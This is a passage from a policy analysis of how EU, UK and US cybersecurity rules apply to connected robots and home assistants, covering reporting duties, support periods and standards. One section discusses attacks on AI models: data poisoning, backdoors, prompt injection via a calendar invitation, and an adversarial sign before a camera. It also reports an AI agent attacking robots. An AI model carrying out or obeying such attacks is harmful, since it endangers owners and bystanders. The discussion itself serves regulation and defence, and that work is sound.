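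- have no known exploitable vulnerabilities when it goes on sale
- be secure in its default settings
- keep out unauthorised users and protect data, commands and programs from tampering
- receive security updates, installed automatically by default where this is suitable, with a way to opt out

The maker must also handle flaws throughout a support period of at least five years, or less if the product's expected use is shorter. The period should reflect how long people actually use the product, so a mower that owners keep for ten years should get about ten years of support. Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends.

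The starting date applies to each unit, not to each model. A mower that first enters the EU market on 10 December 2027 is exempt from the main duties unless someone substantially modifies it later, while an identical mower that enters two days later is subject to them. As with cars, exempt machines will stay in use for years.

A maker that breaks the main duties can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must carry out "sweeps", coordinated checks of one kind of product, and may buy samples under a false identity. If they repeated a sweep of robot vacuums every year and published the totals, they would supply some of the missing data on whether security is improving.

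### The reporting duty and its first test

Makers must report flaws that a malicious actor is exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. This duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and also covers products sold before that date. Makers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited flaw, the final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround is available.

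According to Mondaq's *CRA Reporting Obligations*, the European Commission considers a maker aware once a first assessment shows with sufficient certainty that someone is exploiting its product. The maker must carry out that assessment immediately after any warning sign, but it doesn't need to find the cause first. It doesn't have to report a flaw merely because the flaw exists, so a researcher who takes over their own robot doesn't trigger the reporting deadline, however serious the flaw is.

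Makers report through a single website, which passes each notification to the national response teams concerned. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a fairly basic first version. Staff have to type each notification into an English-language form, and a maker that picks the wrong country's team may have to start again. ENISA plans to add voluntary reports of flaws and near misses later. These could give robot owners something like the confidential reporting system that NASA runs for aviation, although ENISA is less separate from the enforcing authorities than NASA is.

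The attacks on refrigeration controllers began one month after the reporting duty took effect and hit hundreds of supermarkets in France. Copeland, a maker of the controllers, acknowledged a flaw in a discontinued generation. *EU cyber law won't force fixes for fridge controllers* (Martin, 2026) reports that ENISA then confirmed that makers must report attacks on such old products but don't have to repair them. The Act requires repairs only during the support period, and in October 2026 its repair duties did not yet apply to any product.

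WAM's *EU urges action to counter cyberattacks targeting refrigeration systems* (2026) reports that EU agencies reminded makers of the reporting duty after a second wave of cyberattacks on 1 and 2 November. It is unclear whether the agencies did so because makers had failed to report. ENISA does not seem to have published the number of notifications, and its first report on trends is not due until September 2028.

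It can also be hard to determine what happened in an attack. Outlook India's *The Cold War In Europe’s Supermarkets* notes that the exact method used in these attacks was not publicly known. If the attackers used passwords that owners had never changed, a maker might deny that its product had a flaw. The maker would probably still have to report the attack as a severe incident, because that category covers any incident that threatens a product's important functions.

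### Radio, machinery and AI rules

Since 1 August 2025, rules under the Radio Equipment Directive have required most internet-connected devices with Wi-Fi, Bluetooth or another radio to protect personal data and avoid harming networks. Devices that transfer money must also guard against fraud. These requirements address privacy risks, such as a vacuum leaking video, much better than physical risks, such as a stranger moving a robot arm.

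The Machinery Regulation addresses that second danger. On 20 January 2027 it will replace a 2006 directive that has no explicit cybersecurity requirements. Control systems will have to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and manufacturers will have to protect safety-critical software from tampering. Certain safety components that keep learning in use will need an independent assessment. The regulation excludes ordinary household appliances with a wireless connection, such as robot vacuums, but generally covers garden machinery such as mowers.

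Article 15 of the AI Act sets cybersecurity requirements for "high-risk" AI systems. Amendments in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The later date applies to AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover, mainly as a safety component that an independent body has to assess. A model that stops a humanoid robot from hitting people might qualify. Lawmakers argued during the negotiations over whether machinery should follow the AI Act directly, so this depends on how the amended text treats that robot.

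| Machine | Cybersecurity rules in force | Still to come |
|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum | Radio rules, reporting duty | Rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, December 2027 |
| Humanoid | Radio rules, reporting duty | Machinery Regulation, January 2027; rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, December 2027; possibly the AI Act, August 2028 |
| Home assistant on a smart speaker | Radio rules, reporting duty | Rest of the Cyber Resilience Act, with a stricter assessment, December 2027 |

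The Cyber Resilience Act lists smart home assistants, smart door locks and security cameras as "important" products, so they face a stricter assessment. Their makers can assess the products themselves only if they follow an approved standard or certification scheme. Otherwise, an independent body must do the assessment.

A vacuum with a camera is probably not on this list, because products are classified by their core function. Humanoid robots are not on it either. A 41 kg humanoid that walks among people can therefore go through a lighter assessment under this Act than a door lock, although machinery law adds its own checks.

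### Applying the rules to an insecure mower

The Hookii mower had a maintenance connection with no password, and every unit used the same server login. A maker that sold new mowers with these flaws in 2028 would breach several duties.

| Duty in the Cyber Resilience Act | Who must act | By when |
|---|---|---|
| Sell no unit with a known exploitable vulnerability | Maker | Before the unit goes on sale |
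| Require authorisation for access, and protect commands | Maker | Before the unit goes on sale |
| Ship secure default settings | Maker | Before the unit goes on sale |
| Repair flaws and provide free updates | Maker | Without delay, during the support period |
| Stop supplying units believed to breach the rules | Importer and retailer | As soon as they have reason to believe it |
| Report exploitation by an attacker | Maker | First warning within 24 hours |

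Only the last of these duties applies to a mower sold in 2026. The shared login and unencrypted position data would probably also breach the radio rules if the unit entered the market after they took effect.

Researchers found an unidentified outside computer connected to Hookii's server. A maker that now found the same thing would have to investigate at once. It would have 24 hours to send the first warning if it found good evidence of a malicious intruder, but it would not have to report the connection if the computer belonged to one of its own contractors.

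The European Union set no fixed deadline for the repair itself. The final report is due only after a fix or workaround exists, so a maker that never produces one could put off the report indefinitely, although the national response team can ask for updates. From December 2027, an authority could also argue that the maker had failed to act "without delay", but the parties would have to settle what that means case by case.

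Makers will also need a coordinated disclosure policy and a contact address for reports. Hypershell's statement that it was not pursuing such reports would then itself be a breach. The importer is important when a maker has no office in the EU, because the authorities can easily reach it.

### Attacks on the model itself

Article 15 of the AI Act requires developers to take measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err. This covers backdoors and evasion attacks, and arguably prompt injection. But the article applies only to high-risk systems, so it probably doesn't cover robot vacuums or most home assistants.

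The Cyber Resilience Act covers many more products but does not mention such attacks. Its definition of a vulnerability, any weakness or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, is broad enough to include a model that follows instructions planted in text. The duty to protect commands from manipulation that the user has not authorised also fits the attack in which a calendar invitation opened a window. A printed sign in front of a robot's camera is a less certain case, because nobody has tampered with anything inside the robot.

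Language models are widely known to be vulnerable to prompt injection, so under a broad definition of vulnerability, a strict authority could conclude that no product containing one is free of known exploitable vulnerabilities. That reading would ban most new home assistants. It seems unlikely to prevail because the requirement depends on the maker's risk assessment, and a maker could argue that it has limited the harm, for example by not letting the assistant unlock doors. How much remaining risk is acceptable has not been settled.

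The Act may also not cover a model that the robot maker gets from another company. It counts cloud software as part of a product only if the maker developed it or is responsible for its development. If a speaker uses its own maker's model, the Act clearly covers that model. A small robot company that sends requests to another developer's general-purpose model could argue that the model is a separate service. The company would still have to secure its robot against bad output from the model.

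A high-risk product that falls under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act can meet the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15 by complying with the Cyber Resilience Act. But the maker must demonstrate in its declaration that the product has the level of protection Article 15 requires, which is hard without an agreed test.

No harmonised standard seems to include a test for attacks on AI components yet. A product that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements the standard covers. The EN 18031 series, which supports the radio rules, covers matters such as passwords, updates and stored keys, but doesn't require testers to try to fool the camera or plant a hidden instruction. European standards bodies have been drafting a cybersecurity standard for the AI Act. To be useful for robots, it would have to set how many attempts the attacker gets,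 require the attacker to adapt to the product's defences, and require testing of the finished machine.

### Can a certificate stay true?

In *Certifying Ghosts* (July 2026), Mayoral-Vilches argues that the Cyber Resilience Act was out of date before most of it applied. He says it depends on four assumptions: finding flaws takes scarce human skill, a maker can know a product's exploitable flaws on the day of sale, exploitation is rare enough to notice, and repairs keep pace with discovery. In his view, AI agents that search for flaws undermine all four. The Act can cope with a flood of reports if makers set sensible priorities, but not with an unchanged product that becomes easy to attack a week after passing its assessment.

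He reports that, among flaws that somebody eventually exploited, the median time from publication to a working attack fell from 771 days in 2018 to zero in 2025. He notes that the data leave out flaws that nobody exploits, which are now more than 99% of those published, and that most of the fall came before AI agents were in practical use. The data show that makers have little time once attackers take an interest, but not that AI is the reason.

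Mayoral-Vilches also reports a test in which an attacking AI agent achieved 79% of its goals against a Unitree G1 robot and 75% against the Hookii robot mower. These figures fell to 14% and 8% when the robots had a defensive agent installed, which his own company makes. The earlier study found flaws across three household products, but the paper attributes all of them to the mower.

More importantly, these robots do not illustrate his argument. He calls them "conformant", but both relied on secrets shared by a whole fleet and would probably have failed the Act's requirements from the start. A fair test would start with a robot that met those requirements and measure how long it stayed secure.

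The maker's duties under the Act continue after the sale. During the support period, the maker must update its risk assessment, test the product regularly and repair flaws without delay. If it learns that the product no longer complies, it must correct, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also act against a product that complies but is still dangerous. Mayoral-Vilches acknowledges the duty to handle flaws, but points out that only a substantial change to the product triggers a new formal assessment, so a new attack tool does not.

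The reply answers the claim that a maker can rely on an old certificate, since the law doesn't allow that while support lasts, but it is weaker on speed. A duty to repair without delay helps little if attackers need a day and the maker needs 16 weeks, as Unitree did for its robot dog. Owners and service companies add further delays. In an ENISA survey, 45% of IT service management providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026). Those companies don't maintain household robots, and automatic updates should help at home, but when a robot's software affects its movements, each update also needs testing first.

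The reply fails completely once support ends, as it did for the discontinued refrigeration controllers. It is also weak for trained models, because retraining does not reliably repair them.

Mayoral-Vilches proposes that AI agents should keep testing products against current attack methods, and that a large jump in attackers' abilities should trigger a new assessment. The Act can sensibly be read as already requiring regular testing with the latest tools. Requiring every manufacturer to run a defensive agent on its robots would be much harder to justify on present evidence. Many of the robot flaws found so far are so basic that an honest first assessment would have caught them.

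### Britain and the United States

The United Kingdom's rules took effect earlier but require less. Since 29 April 2024, its Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has banned universal and easily guessed default passwords on connected consumer products. Makers must also provide a contact for reporting flaws and state how long they will supply security updates, though they can choose that period. Fines can reach £10 million or 4% of worldwide turnover.

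The password rule restricts the passwords a product uses but doesn't appear to require a password, so it might not prohibit the mower's open maintenance connection.

The United States chose a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark, which the Federal Communications Commission approved in 2024 for wireless consumer devices. UL Solutions, the testing company chosen to run the scheme, withdrew in December 2025, before any labelled products reached shops. Even a working label would help only buyers who look for it, and the maker of an insecure mower could choose not to apply.
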